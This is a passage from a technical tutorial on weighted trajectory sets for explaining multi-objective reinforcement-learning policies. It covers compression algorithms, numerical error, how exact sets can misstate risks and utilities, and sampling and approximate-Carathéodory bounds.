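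In this case, expanding and compressing takes about one-fortieth as much computation as flow decomposition, ignoring the constant factors that the bounds omit. When there are at least as many states as objectives, each term of the bound for expanding and compressing is at most k³H|S|², which is only part of the bound for flow decomposition. Based on these figures, the main reason to prefer flow decomposition would be to reuse the paths with new rewards.

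Both bounds allow for a policy that can move from any state to any other, which a robot on a street network cannot do. If each state has at most two possible next states, the sums in the dynamic program have at most two terms and the graph has at most 2H|S| edges. Expanding and compressing then takes about 0.6 million operations, and flow decomposition takes about 25 million. Both algorithms need far fewer operations than under the original bounds, but flow decomposition still needs about forty times as many as expanding and compressing.

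Neither bound helps if the states themselves are too many to list. The delivery robot's city has only 4,000 states because each one records the crowds on a single street. If each state recorded the crowds at all 2,000 junctions, there would be more than 2²⁰⁰⁰ states, and even the dynamic program would be infeasible.

### Randomised policies and mixtures

Shao and colleagues present both algorithms for deterministic policies and remark that they extend easily to randomised ones. The dynamic program then needs an average over actions as well as over next states. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, write out this recursion for several objectives. In the notation used here it becomes

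Q(s, a, h) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′, h − 1),

V(s, h) = Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a, h),

where the first sum runs over next states and the second over actions. Q(s, a, h) is the average return from taking action a now and following the policy for the remaining h − 1 steps. Qiu and colleagues also let the policy, the rewards and the transition probabilities change from step to step, which needs no change of method here, because the program already treats each time step separately.

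A partial run must now record its actions, since two actions can lead to the same state and earn different rewards. The simplest approach extends each run by every pair of action and next state. With three objectives, 1,000 states and four actions, C4 would receive up to 4 × 4 × 1,000 = 16,000 vectors per round. The program can save work by adding the action and the next state separately. It first extends each run by each action, scores each candidate as Φ(τ) + Q(sₜ, a, H − t), and compresses at most 16 vectors. It then adds the next state and compresses at most 4,000. The mean stays exact because each of the two steps splits a score into parts whose average equals that score. In flow decomposition, each action gets its own edge.

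A *mixture* of policies chooses one policy at random before the run begins and follows it to the end. Shao and colleagues need mixtures with a *do-nothing policy*, which leaves the system in its initial state and earns zero on every objective. If the robot follows policy π with probability α and otherwise does nothing, its value vector is α times that of π. The learning procedure described later uses this to scale policies down. The robot must choose only once, at the start, because a robot that chose again at every step might wait for two steps and then set out, which would be a different policy with a different value.

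To represent a mixture, the program finds a weighted trajectory set for each policy, multiplies each set's weights by the probability of choosing that policy, joins the sets into one list and runs C4 on it. The do-nothing policy has only one trajectory, so the list has at most k + 2 entries and C4 has to remove at most one.

For example, one exact set for the earlier delivery policy with value (6, 5) has weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 on runs that earn (10, 0), (0, 10) and (10, 10). Mixing this policy evenly with doing nothing halves these weights to 0.25, 0.2 and 0.05 and adds a do-nothing run with a weight of 0.5. C4 then drops the third run and changes the remaining weights to 0.3, 0.25 and 0.45. The average is still (3, 2.5), half of (6, 5), but the do-nothing run has a weight of 0.45 even though the robot stays at home half the time.

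Many of the comparison queries differ only in α, so the program can store the set for π and repeat only this last step, which takes time of order k³. The overall running time that Shao and colleagues give for learning with weighted sets multiplies the time to build sets by log(k/ε), as if new queries needed new sets, but storing the sets avoids most of that work.

### Faster Carathéodory solvers

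Both algorithms use C4 as a subroutine, and faster methods can replace it. How much time they save depends on the number of objectives, k. In the example with k = 3, compression accounts for less than 3% of the operations in expanding and compressing, so even an instantaneous solver would save little time. With k = 11, as in the Amsterdam traffic study, compression rises to about 1.5 billion operations and the dynamic program to 1.1 billion. In general, compression starts to dominate when k³ exceeds |S|.

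One way to speed up the construction is to discard vectors in groups. Maalouf and colleagues divide the n vectors into a few clusters of roughly equal size and run the ordinary construction on the clusters' weighted means. For vectors with d entries, this keeps at most d + 1 means, and all the vectors in the other clusters are discarded. Vectors in the surviving clusters keep their relative weights, scaled so that each cluster's total matches its new weight. The procedure then repeats on the remaining vectors. In their illustration, 48 points in the plane form eight clusters of six, and three clusters survive the first round, so a calculation on eight means removes 30 points.

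The total time is O(nd + d⁴ log n), compared with O(nd³) for handling the vectors a few at a time. In the three-objective example, one round of expanding and compressing may produce 4,000 vectors, which gives bounds of roughly 13,000 and 108,000, again ignoring constants. Maalouf and colleagues describe their algorithm as the first with this running time, but Litterer and Lyons had already published a very similar one. The earlier algorithm forms 2(d + 1) groups, keeps at most half of them in each pass, and has a bound of the same order if solving one system of equations takes O(d³) time.

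Another approach reduces the computation needed for each removal. C4 solves a new system of equations in every pass, even if only one of the k + 2 vectors has changed since the last one. *Efficient and Robust Carathéodory-Steinitz Pruning of Positive Discrete Measures* (Bělík, Chan and Narayan, 2025) keeps a factorised form of the system and updates it when one vector replaces another. The updates use Givens rotations, which turn two coordinates at a time so that a chosen entry becomes zero. Every pass after the first then takes order k² operations instead of order k³. The method chooses which vector to remove by the same rule as C4, so it could replace C4 directly. With 11 objectives, it would reduce the compression term in the example from about 1.5 billion operations to about 130 million, and the dynamic program would again take more operations than the compression.

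The method also needs little memory, because it reads the vectors one at a time and stores only about k² numbers. Bělík and colleagues used it to reduce sets of a billion points to about 70. The full matrix would have taken some 560 gigabytes. The method would suit flow decomposition, which can record up to 100 million paths in the example. A program could pass each path to the solver right after removing it from the flow, and would never have to store more than k + 2 paths.

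Bělík and colleagues timed the method with the best bound against two general-purpose alternatives on random data. *Non-negative least squares* looks for non-negative weights that bring the weighted average as close as possible to the target. *Linear programming* minimises a linear function of the weights among all choices that reproduce the average. Non-negative least squares was the fastest of the three, although its worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of points, and linear programming was the slowest. Both alternatives normally need the whole list in memory.

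### Rounding error

All these methods are exact in theory, but computers usually store numbers to about 16 significant digits, so a weight that should be zero may come out as 10⁻¹⁷ or −10⁻¹⁷. With the positive value, a program that tests for exact zeros would keep a run that should have been dropped, and with the negative value, the set would contain a negative weight. The program should therefore explicitly set the selected vector's weight to zero and treat other tiny weights as zero. Litterer and Lyons also warn that the systems of equations are singular, and they solve them with the singular value decomposition, which is slower but more stable than ordinary elimination.

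The resulting errors in the average are normally very small. Maalouf and colleagues report differences of about 10⁻¹⁵ from compression in their regression experiments. Numbers stored in 32 bits, which are common on graphics processors, hold only about seven significant digits and leave much less room for error. Shao and colleagues do not analyse how errors build up over H rounds of compression.

Rounding can have a much larger effect on which runs stay in the set. In the earlier example with four deliveries, an error in the last digit could break the tie and determine whether the set includes the failed delivery.

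Bělík and colleagues prove that sufficiently small changes in the input weights produce proportionately small changes in the output weights, provided that there are no ties, the vectors are in general position, and their order stays the same. In their experiments, all three solvers tolerated small changes to existing weights, but their own method failed first as the changes grew. When they instead added 10,000 new points with tiny weights, non-negative least squares became completely unstable, while their method stayed relatively stable.

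A program can easily check the average of a finished set against V(s₀, H), which is already in the dynamic programming table. If they differ, the program can keep the selected runs and solve for their weights again, using the k equations for the average and the one that makes the weights sum to 1. To select the same runs each time, it needs a fixed order for the states and a fixed rule for breaking ties.

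## What an exact set can misstate, and how to choose a better one

A program that checks a finished set against V(s₀, H) confirms only k averages. In the earlier example with four possible deliveries, total failure has a true probability of 20%, but one exact set shows it at 40% and the other at 0%.

The sets also misstate how speed and safety are related. Under the policy, 60% of runs are fast, 50% are safe and 30% are both, so speed and safety are unrelated. The set with the failed run gives 50% weight to the delivery that is both fast and safe, which suggests that fast runs tend to be safe. The other set gives that delivery 10%, which suggests that the robot gains speed by taking risks.

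Shao and colleagues write that the sets "preserve all the information regarding the multi-objective values of policies". This is correct because they define a policy's value as its average return. Whether the average is enough depends on what the person wants from the policy.

### Utility of the average and average utility

A *utility function* u turns a return vector into a single number that says how good it is for a particular person. It need not be linear. Researchers in multi-objective decision making apply it to a policy in two ways:

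- The *utility of the average*, u(E[Φ(τ)]), which they call *scalarised expected returns*. It averages the runs and then asks how good the average is.
- The *average utility*, E[u(Φ(τ))], which they call *expected scalarised returns*. It asks how good each run is and then averages the answers.

The two agree if u is linear, but otherwise they can lead to opposite choices. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) gives a small example. One action leads to a reward of (3, 0) or (0, 3) with equal probability, another always leads to (1, 1), and the person's utility is the product of the two objectives. Without discounting, the gamble's average reward is (1.5, 1.5), which has a utility of 2.25, compared with 1 for the certain reward. But every run of the gamble has a utility of 0, so its average utility is 0, and the certain reward is better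 by that measure.

Roijers and colleagues recommend the utility of the average when the same person uses a policy many times and the returns add up. They recommend average utility when the policy runs only a few times or serves a different person each time. For example, a patient who undergoes a treatment once gains nothing from a good average over other patients. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2022), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, illustrate the difference with a daily commute. If the employer is flexible, early arrivals make up for late ones and the average matters, but if the employer fines every late arrival, each journey matters separately. They describe the utility of the average as the usual criterion in planning and reinforcement learning, where average utility is badly understudied. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware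 and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that average utility accounts for risk automatically.

An exact set preserves the utility of the average for any u, because u(Σ pᵢ Φ(τᵢ)) = u(V). It is guaranteed to preserve average utility only if u is linear, apart from an added constant. For example, a customer who values only deliveries that are both fast and safe has u = 1 for the run that earns (10, 10) and u = 0 for the rest. The policy's average utility for this customer is 0.3, but the two exact sets give 0.5 and 0.1.

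### Catching a flight

Choosing between driving and taking the subway to the airport shows why someone might care about more than the average. The drive takes 54 minutes on average, with a 10% chance of taking three hours, and the subway always takes 60 minutes. Someone who makes the trip 20 times and has no deadline has good reason to drive, because they will spend about 18 hours in the car instead of 20 hours on the subway.

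Now suppose the traveller has a flight to catch and the gate closes 90 minutes after they leave home. If missing the flight is as bad for them as c extra minutes of travel, the drive averages 54 + 0.1c minutes, including that penalty. The subway is better whenever c is more than 60. Most people would accept an extra hour of travel to avoid missing a flight, so taking the subway is reasonable.

The weighted set here is exact, since the drive has only two possible journeys and their weights are the true probabilities. Either traveller can work out what they need from it. The error can arise when a learning algorithm interprets the answer. If travel time is the only objective, no non-negative weight on it makes a 60-minute average better than a 54-minute one. If cost is a second objective and the subway is cheaper, the algorithm will infer that the traveller cares a lot about money. It might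 then recommend a cheap bus that often gets stuck in traffic.

When there are more possible journeys, the set can mislead the traveller as well. The drive described in the section on Carathéodory's theorem takes 30, 40, 60 or 120 minutes with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and averages 50 minutes. The table compares it with a 60-minute subway ride for two travellers, one who considers a missed flight as bad as 70 extra minutes and one who considers it as bad as 200.

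| | Chance of missing the flight | Average cost if c = 70 | Average cost if c = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drive itself | 10% | 57 | 70 |
| Exact set: 40 and 60 minutes, 50% each | 0% | 50 | 50 |
| Exact set: 30 minutes at 78%, 120 minutes at 22% | 22% | 66 | 94 |
| Subway | 0% | 60 | 60 |

The traveller with c = 70 should drive, but would take the subway after seeing the set with the two-hour journey. The traveller with c = 200 should take the subway, but would drive after seeing the other set.

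Totals for a whole run can also hide what happens within it. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) discusses a small company whose workers handle toxic substances. Harm can come from a high dose in one day, from the total over a month or from the average over a much longer period, and in each case it rises non-linearly with the dose. In their example, the harm curve for a single day is steepest at a dose of 25 and the curve for a month is steepest at 400. A worker could reach 400 in a month with about 13 a day for 30 days or 50 a day for eight days, but only the second schedule goes far above 25 on any day. Mertens and colleagues argue that an employer has to consider all three timescales at once and that existing methods handle only one at a time. If a month is one run and the objectives are the workers' doses, an exact set is reliable only for the long-term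 average.

### Features outside the list of objectives

People may also care about things that nobody included among the objectives. Suppose that a person values a run at ⟨w, Φ(τ)⟩ + βg(τ), where g is an unlisted feature, such as whether the robot drives along a canal, and β is the weight they give it. The average over the policy's runs is

⟨w, V⟩ + β Σ q(τ) g(τ),

and the average over an exact set is

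⟨w, V⟩ + β Σ pᵢ g(τᵢ).

The listed objectives cancel, so the error is β times the gap between the feature's average in the set and its true average. The error in the difference between two policies is β times the difference between their gaps. Gaps of the same size and sign therefore cancel, but gaps with opposite signs add up.

In the example with four deliveries, suppose that only the fast but unsafe run follows the canal, and that the person values following the canal at 10 points. With w = (2, 1), the listed objectives are worth 17. The canal run has a true probability of 0.3, so the policy is worth 17 + 0.3 × 10 = 20. The two exact sets give that run weights of 0.1 and 0.5, so the policy appears to this person to be worth 18 under the first set and 22 under the second. The market route, which is nowhere near the canal, is worth 19. A person who can detect differences of more than half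 a point would prefer the market route after seeing the first set and reject it after seeing the second.

A missed flight fits the same formula, with g = 1 for a late arrival and β = −c. More generally, any non-linear part of a person's utility acts like an unlisted feature.

The error is small if the listed objectives nearly determine the feature. Piazzon, Sommariva and Vianello (2016), in *Caratheodory-Tchakaloff Subsampling*, prove a general bound for weighted sums that applies directly to exact sets. If the best linear formula for predicting the feature from the listed objectives, with a constant term, is off by at most e on any run the policy can produce, then the feature's average in an exact set is within 2e of its true average. The formula has the same average in the set as under the policy, so the difference comes only from its prediction errors, which average at most e in the set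 and at most e under the policy.

If a formula based on speed and safety predicts the robot's battery use to within 1% of a full charge on every run, the average battery use calculated from an exact set is off by at most two percentage points. Total failure is much harder to predict with such a formula. In the example with four deliveries, the best formula is 0.75 − 0.05 × speed − 0.05 × safety, which is off by 0.25 on every run, so the bound is 0.5. The actual error of either set is 0.2.

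The bound doesn't help with a feature nobody has thought of. Hayes and colleagues describe a traffic controller that treats pollution as one objective. Its users see on a map of the results that pollution is high around a school, so they split the objective into one for the whole city and one for sensitive places. The citywide average would not have shown them this. A few example runs might reveal it if they happened to include the school, but a set can be exact without including such runs.

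### Who chooses the set

The exact set that C4 produces depends on the order of the vectors and on the rule for removing them. Bělík and colleagues note that this rule can take the vectors into account, so whoever builds the set has a lot of freedom.

A company that sells the delivery robot could show customers the exact set without the failed run and represent a competitor's robot by a set that gives failures as much weight as possible. Both sets would pass any check of the averages. Even if the two robots followed the same policy, with a true failure rate of 20%, customers would see 0% for one and 40% for the other. A customer with w = (2, 1) who deducts 10 extra points for every failure would value the sets at 17 and 13. A programmer who tries several vector orders and keeps the set that looks best would get the same result without intending to mislead anyone.

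The exact value property somewhat limits how much a set can flatter a policy. If the policy averaged (2, 2), every exact set built from the same four returns would give the failed run a weight of at least 60%, because giving it less would make the average too high. Policies with good averages and many different runs leave more room for flattery, especially in features that have little to do with the objectives. For example, a near miss with a cyclist may not lower the return, and the builder can then usually replace that run with another.

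Someone with access to the model can measure this freedom by using the linear program described below to compute the smallest and largest total weight that any exact set could give to an event. If the range is 0 to 40%, customers can learn almost nothing from the weight in the set about how often the event occurs. A customer could also ask the company to commit to a selection rule before it sees the runs, or have someone else build the sets for all the policies by the same rule.

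### Adding an indicator for an event

The surest way to get an event's probability right is to add the event's *indicator* to the objectives. The indicator equals 1 if the event happens during a run and 0 if it does not, so its average is the event's probability. Each return vector then has k + 1 entries instead of k, and an exact set needs at most k + 2 runs instead of k + 1.

Carathéodory's theorem allows this because it applies to any list of numbers attached to the runs. *A Randomized Algorithm to Reduce the Support of Discrete Measures* (2020) uses it to match the averages of n arbitrary functions with at most n + 1 points. *Approximation of Optimal Transport problems with marginal moments constraints* (2019) gives a version with n points, but its weights need not sum to 1. Requiring that they do adds one condition, which brings the bound back to n + 1.

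In the example with four deliveries, adding an indicator for total failure raises the limit from three runs to four. The only exact set is then the policy's full list of runs with their true probabilities. For the drive with four possible durations, adding an indicator for missing the flight fixes the weight of the two-hour journey at 10%. One exact set has 40 minutes at 80%, 60 minutes at 10% and 120 minutes at 10%, which still averages 50 minutes. This set gives the right average cost for both travellers, whatever value they put on the flight, as long as they treat the 10% as a 10% chance.

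The same holds for any utility that is a linear combination of the quantities the set matches. However, an indicator records just whether an event occurs, so unless crash severity is also an objective, the set may represent all crashes by one crash that only scratched a bumper.

Some objectives already work as indicators. Shao and colleagues defend exact sets partly on the grounds that a small random sample of runs would probably miss rare crashes. If the safety objective deducts the same amount for every crash and nothing for anything else, the exact value property guarantees the right weight on crashes. But if the objective also deducts points for passing too close to pedestrians, a set can match the average deduction with a few close passes and no crashes.

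The algorithms of the previous section also need, at each step, the chance that the event will occur by the end of the run. The state therefore has to record whether the event has already occurred, which at most doubles the number of states. If the event depends only on the robot's moves, adding one indicator to a problem with three objectives, 1,000 states and 100 steps raises the bound for expanding and compressing from about 308 million operations to about 826 million. For a missed deadline, the state has to include the time elapsed, which may add many more states.

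### Matching the spread

An indicator requires someone to name the event in advance. We can instead match the *second moments*, which are the averages of each objective's square and of the product of each pair of objectives. Together with the ordinary averages, they determine how much each objective varies and how the objectives vary together. Bayer and Teichmann's *The proof of Tchakaloff's Theorem* shows that finitely many points with positive weights can match all moments up to any chosen degree, as long as those moments exist.

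Three objectives give three averages, three squares and three pairwise products, nine quantities in total, so the limit rises from 4 runs to 10. For k objectives, the limit is (k + 1)(k + 2)/2.

| Objectives | Averages only | With one indicator | With all second moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| 11 | 12 | 13 | 78 |

Comparing two policies doubles these figures. With the 11 traffic measures from Amsterdam, a person might have to read 156 runs to answer one question.

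Matching the second moments makes the average of any quadratic utility exact, but only limits the error in the probability of an event. For the drive with four durations, the average square is 3,140. Two exact sets of three runs match both this and the average of 50 minutes:

- 30 minutes at 49.6%, 60 minutes at 42.2% and 120 minutes at 8.1%
- 40 minutes at 83.8%, 60 minutes at 5% and 120 minutes at 11.3%

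All other weightings that match both quantities lie between these two, so the possible weight of the two-hour journey has narrowed from 0–22% to about 8–11%. The indicator gives exactly 10% with the same number of runs, but it is exact only for that event. Matching the second moments gets fairly close without requiring anyone to know that the traveller has a flight to catch.

In the example with four deliveries, the squares add no information because every return is 0 or 10, so its square is always ten times the return. Only the product of speed and safety is new. It averages 30 under the policy, but 50 in one set and 10 in the other. Matching this average restores all four runs with their true probabilities. The set then has four runs, fewer than the general limit of six for two objectives.

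Second moments do not require any extra states. Hayes and colleagues explain that a non-linear utility generally does not split into a part for the rewards already earned and a part for those still to come, which is why many standard methods fail with average utility. Products can be multiplied out, however. Let Mₐᵦ(s, h) be the average product of the returns on objectives a and b over h steps from state s. For a fixed policy, with R standing for R(s, π(s)),

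Mₐᵦ(s, h + 1) = RₐRᵦ + Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) [Rₐ Vᵦ(s′, h) + Rᵦ Vₐ(s′, h) + Mₐᵦ(s′, h)],

where the sum runs over the next states. A program can fill in this table along with the one for V. It then gives each partial run an extra score for the pair,

ΦₐΦᵦ + Φₐ Vᵦ + Φᵦ Vₐ + Mₐᵦ,

in which Φ is the return so far and V and M refer to the remaining steps. Taking a equal to b gives the squares. This score is the expected product for all complete runs that begin with the partial run, so expanding and compressing remains exact. With three objectives and the same 1,000 states and 100 steps, the bound rises to about 1.6 billion operations.

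### Choosing among exact sets with a linear program

Adding quantities makes the list longer. It is also possible to keep the list short and choose more carefully among the sets that are already exact. Suppose that a program has n candidate runs and gives each a cost cⱼ, which is low if the run is suitable for showing to a person. It then solves a linear program:

minimise Σ cⱼpⱼ, subject to Σ pⱼΦ(τⱼ) = V, Σ pⱼ = 1 and all pⱼ ≥ 0.

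The candidates can be all the policy's runs, if there are few, or the paths recorded by flow decomposition, which always allow at least one exact solution.

The solution needs no more than k + 1 runs. The weightings that satisfy the constraints form a *polytope*, a shape with flat sides and corners. Suppose one of them has positive weights on k + 2 or more runs. Then, as in the proof of Carathéodory's theorem, some list x of numbers, not all zero, shifts weight between these runs without changing the average. Adding or subtracting a small multiple of x gives two other exact weightings, and the original lies halfway between them, so it cannot be a corner. Every corner, or *basic solution*, therefore gives positive weight to at most k + 1 runs.

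Some corner always has the lowest objective value. Moving along x changes the objective at a constant rate, so at least one of the two directions does not increase it. We can move in that direction until a weight reaches zero, and repeat this until no such x is left. The *simplex method*, a standard algorithm for linear programs, moves from corner to corner until no neighbouring corner has a lower objective value. Piazzon and colleagues note that its worst-case running time is exponential but that it usually performs well in practice.

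The choice of cost determines which set the person sees. If "typical" means probable, the cost of a run can be −log q(τ), which is higher for rarer runs. If it means close to the average, the cost can be the distance between the run's return and V. For the drive with four durations, there are four basic solutions:

| Exact set | Average rarity (−log q) | Average distance from 50 minutes | Weight on the two-hour drive |
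|---|---|---|---|
| 40 min (50%), 60 min (50%) | 1.15 | 10 | 0% |
| 40 min (87.5%), 120 min (12.5%) | 0.89 | 17.5 | 12.5% |
| 30 min (33%), 60 min (67%) | 1.61 | 13.3 | 0% |
| 30 min (78%), 120 min (22%) | 1.76 | 31.1 | 22% |

The rarity rule selects the set with the 40-minute and two-hour journeys, which gives the two-hour journey nearly its true probability of 10%. The distance rule selects the 40-minute and 60-minute journeys and omits the two-hour one. The distance rule systematically avoids extreme runs, which are often the ones a person needs to know about.

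A cost can also be useless for choosing between exact sets. Piazzon and colleagues warn against costs that are linear combinations of the matched quantities, because their total is the same for every exact set. Rarity is such a cost in the example with four deliveries. Each fast run has a probability of 0.3 and each slow run 0.2, so rarity depends only on speed, whose average is fixed. The set without the failed run therefore has the same total cost as the one that gives it 40% of the weight. Minimising the sum of the weights, a common way of finding short lists in other problems, also fails because the weights always sum to 1.

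If cⱼ is the length of a run's description, the linear program minimises the weighted average length. The set that is quickest to read has the smallest total length, because a person has to read every run with a positive weight in full, even one with a weight of 1%. Minimising the total is a harder, combinatorial problem, but with few objectives and a modest number of candidates, a program can try every combination. For two objectives and 100 candidates, there are 161,700 sets of three runs, and checking each one means solving three equations.

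The linear program can also include an event's indicator as a further constraint, so that it chooses only among sets that give the event its correct probability. For the drive, this leaves two basic solutions that both include the two-hour journey at 10%, one with the 30-minute and 60-minute drives and the other with the 40-minute and 60-minute drives. Choosing by rarity or by distance now gives the second, with 40 minutes at 80%, 60 minutes at 10% and two hours at 10%. Compared with the true probabilities, this set omits the 30-minute drive, which had 20%, and gives the 40-minute drive 30 percentage points more and the 60-minute drive 10 fewer.

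## Sets built from sampled runs, and shorter approximate sets

The constructions so far start from a list of runs or from known transition probabilities, but often a program has neither. It may only be able to run the policy in a simulator, any number of times, without access to the probability of each next state. Simulation also works for problems with far too many states for dynamic programming. With a simulator, the simplest approach is to draw n runs, show them all and give each a weight of 1/n.

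### How many runs a plain sample needs

Divide each objective's return by its highest possible value, so that it lies between 0 and 1. *Hoeffding's inequality*, a standard result about averages of bounded random quantities, limits the chance that the average of n independent runs misses the true average by ε′ or more:

P(|sample average − true average| ≥ ε′) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε′²).

The prime distinguishes this error from the threshold ε below which a person cannot tell two policies apart. With k objectives, the chance that at least one average is off by ε′ is at most the sum of the k separate chances, 2k exp(−2nε′²). Setting this sum equal to an acceptable failure probability δ and solving for n gives

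n = ln(2k/δ) / (2ε′²).

For three objectives, an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, n is ln(120)/0.005, or 958 runs. For eleven objectives, n is 1,218, so it grows slowly with the number of objectives, k, but halving the error quadruples it. Shao and colleagues give the same order of growth, log k/ε′², for the case where the set does not have to match the policy's value exactly.

Few people would read 958 runs. With only 20 runs, the same formula guarantees an error of at most 0.35, about a third of the scale. The typical error is smaller, since the standard deviation of an average of 20 such returns is at most 0.11.

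Rare events are a worse problem. If a car crashes in one run out of 1,000, 20 sampled runs have about a 98% chance (0.999²⁰) of including no crash. In the other 2% of cases, a crash gets a weight of at least 5%, 50 times its true probability. Even with 958 runs, the chance of seeing no crash is 38%, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one takes 2,995 runs. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't rule out missing the crash, because a sample without crashes underestimates the crash rate by only 0.001, well within the permitted error of 0.05.

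Shao and colleagues make this objection for crash probabilities between ε′⁴ and ε′², and conclude that users who care only about safety would probably see no unsafe run. With ε′ = 0.05, that range is 1 in 160,000 to 1 in 400. A sample of 958 runs has a 0.6% chance of including at least one crash at the lower probability and a 91% chance at the higher one, so the conclusion is wrong for the most frequent crashes in the range.

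If the objective counts only crashes, by contrast, an exact set must include crashes at their true total weight of 0.1%. For a second car that crashes once in 10,000 runs, that weight would be 0.01%. A sample of 20 runs from each car, however, would usually include no crashes for either.

### Sampling first, then compressing

The number of runs a program draws need not be the number it shows. C4 accepts any finite list of return vectors with weights, including a sample:

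1. Run the policy n times in the simulator and store each run with its return vector.
2. Give every run a weight of 1/n.
3. Apply C4, which leaves at most k + 1 runs whose weighted average equals the sample average.

The policy produced every run in the result, so the support condition holds. C4 takes time of order nk³, so large samples are practical. For the two-objective delivery robot, 877 runs give an error of at most half a point out of 10, with 95% confidence. A million runs reduce this to about 0.015 points, and C4 needs roughly 8 million operations to compress them. In both cases, the person sees at most three runs.

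Compression adds no error to the averages, so their only error comes from sampling. Suppose this sampling error shifts each policy's personal value by at most η. In a comparison query, a person who prefers one set to the other by more than ε then truly values its policy more by at least ε − 2η. If η is less than half of ε, every stated preference is for the better policy. An answer of "indistinguishable" means that the true gap is at most ε + 2η. For the person with w = (2, 1), an error of half a point on each objective gives η = 1.5, which could reverse the choice between the market route at 19 and the ring road at 18. With a million runs, η is about 0.04.

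For rare events, the compressed set is no more accurate than the sample. If one of the objectives measures crashes, their total weight in the set equals their share of the sample, which is zero if the sample has none. Estimating a probability of 1 in 1,000 to within 10% of its value, with 95% confidence, takes about 384,000 runs. If no objective measures crashes, C4 can discard every crash, even from a million-run sample that contains 1,000 of them.

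### When the model is learned

A program without a simulator can estimate the transition probabilities from data and treat the result as the true model. Shao and colleagues suggest this as future work and note that the final policy would then have errors from the estimated model as well as from their algorithms.

Errors in the learned model also affect the weighted sets. Suppose a program has recorded the robot reaching the market square 40 times and finding it crowded six times. It estimates the chance of a crowd at 15%, when the true figure is 25%. An exact set for the learned model has a clear run at 85% and a crowded run at 15%, which average (7.4, 5.4) instead of (7, 5). For the person with w = (2, 1), the market route now seems better than the ring road by 2.2 points instead of 1. With ε = 1, they would state a preference between two policies that they cannot actually tell apart. Drawing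 more runs from the learned model would not help, because those runs would be based on the same wrong probabilities.

Small errors also add up over a run. If the model misplaces at most a share δ of the probability at each step, it misplaces at most Hδ of the probability over whole runs of H steps. A run can score up to H points on each objective, so each objective's average is off by at most H²δ. For 100 steps and δ = 0.001, this bound allows an error of 10 points out of 100.

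The learned model also determines which runs count as possible. If the data contain no crashes, the model may give crashes a probability of zero, and then no set built from it can include one. A model that smooths its estimates may allow moves that never happen, such as the commuter's jump from Manhattan to New Orleans. Recorded runs of the real robot contain only moves that happened, though they can still miss crashes, and a program can compress them directly.

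### When k + 1 runs are too many

With dozens of objectives, even k + 1 runs are a lot to read. The *approximate Carathéodory theorem* gives a shorter list in exchange for a small error. In the version that Barman (2014), in *Approximating Nash Equilibria and Dense Subgraphs*, proves, the runs have equal weights and may appear more than once. If no return vector is longer than γ, some list of 8γ²/ε′² runs has an average within a distance ε′ of the value vector. (Barman's general formula is 4pγ²/ε′², where p says how to measure distance, and p = 2 is ordinary straight-line distance.)

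For ordinary distance, γ²/ε′² runs are enough, a bound that *Approximate Carathéodory bounds via Discrepancy Theory* (2022) describes as folklore. If we draw m runs at random from the policy, the expected squared distance between their average and V is the total variance of the returns divided by m, which is at most γ²/m. At least one list of m runs must do as well as this expected value, so its error is at most γ/√m.

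The number of objectives does not appear in the bound, but γ can depend on it. If each of k returns lies between 0 and 1, a return vector can have length √k, and the bound becomes k/ε′². For errors below 1, this is always at least as large as the size of the exact set.

A fairer measure is the *root-mean-square error* r, the square root of the average squared error per objective. A return between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so the same proof gives a list of 1/(4r²) runs for any k. That is 25 runs for r = 0.1 and 100 for r = 0.05. The guaranteed list is shorter than k + 1 runs only if k is at least 1/(4r²). For the 11 traffic measures from Amsterdam, cutting the list from 12 runs to 11 would allow an error of about 15% of the scale. Fewer runs are needed when the variance is below 1/4. If each return has a standard deviation of 0.2, four runs are enough for r = 0.1.

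A small root-mean-square error can still be a large error for a particular person. With 100 objectives and r = 0.1, someone who weights them all equally sees a policy's value to within 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who cares about just one objective gets no useful guarantee, because the whole error could fall on that objective. Limiting the error on every objective to ε′ reintroduces the logarithm from Hoeffding's inequality, and some list of just over ln(2k)/(2ε′²) runs meets this limit. For 100 objectives and an error of 0.1, that is 265 runs, compared with 101 for an exact set. At that accuracy, this bound is smaller than the size of an exact set only with more than about 320 objectives.

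### Building the shorter set

Barman's proof starts from an exact solution and samples from it. Mirrokni, Paes Leme and colleagues (2015), in *Tight Bounds for Approximate Carathéodory and Beyond*, showed that neither the exact solution nor the randomness is necessary. Combettes and Pokutta (2019), in *Revisiting the Approximate Carathéodory Problem via the Frank-Wolfe Algorithm*, gave a simpler method with the same order of guarantee. It works as follows:

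1. Start with any one run and let x be its return vector.
2. Compute the direction V − x in which the average has to move.
3. Find the run that lies furthest in that direction, meaning the one with the largest inner product ⟨V − x, Φ(τ)⟩.
4. Shift weight from the current set to this run until x is as close to V as possible, and return to step 2.

Each round adds at most one run, so the program can stop when the error is small enough or the list is as long as a person will read. Here is the method on the policy with four possible deliveries and a value vector of (6, 5), starting from the fast and safe delivery:

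| Rounds | Fast and safe (10, 10) | Failed (0, 0) | Fast but unsafe (10, 0) | Average | Distance from (6, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – | – | (10, 10) | 6.40 |
| 1 | 55% | 45% | – | (5.5, 5.5) | 0.71 |
| 2 | 49.6% | 40.5% | 9.9% | (5.95, 4.96) | 0.07 |

After one round, a weighted average of two runs is within about 0.7 points of the value vector. A variant called *fully corrective Frank–Wolfe* recomputes all the weights whenever it adds a run. In the second round, it would give weights of 50%, 40% and 10%, which reproduce the value vector exactly.

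Step 3 does not require a list of runs. Mirrokni and colleagues point out that a program only has to be able to optimise a linear function over the points. For a policy with a known model, this is another dynamic program. With d = V − x,

B(s, h + 1) = ⟨d, R(s, π(s))⟩ + max B(s′, h),

where the maximum is over next states s′ with a probability above zero, and B(s, 0) = 0. Following the best choices from the initial state gives the run. With only a simulator, the program can search a large sample instead and use the sample average as V.

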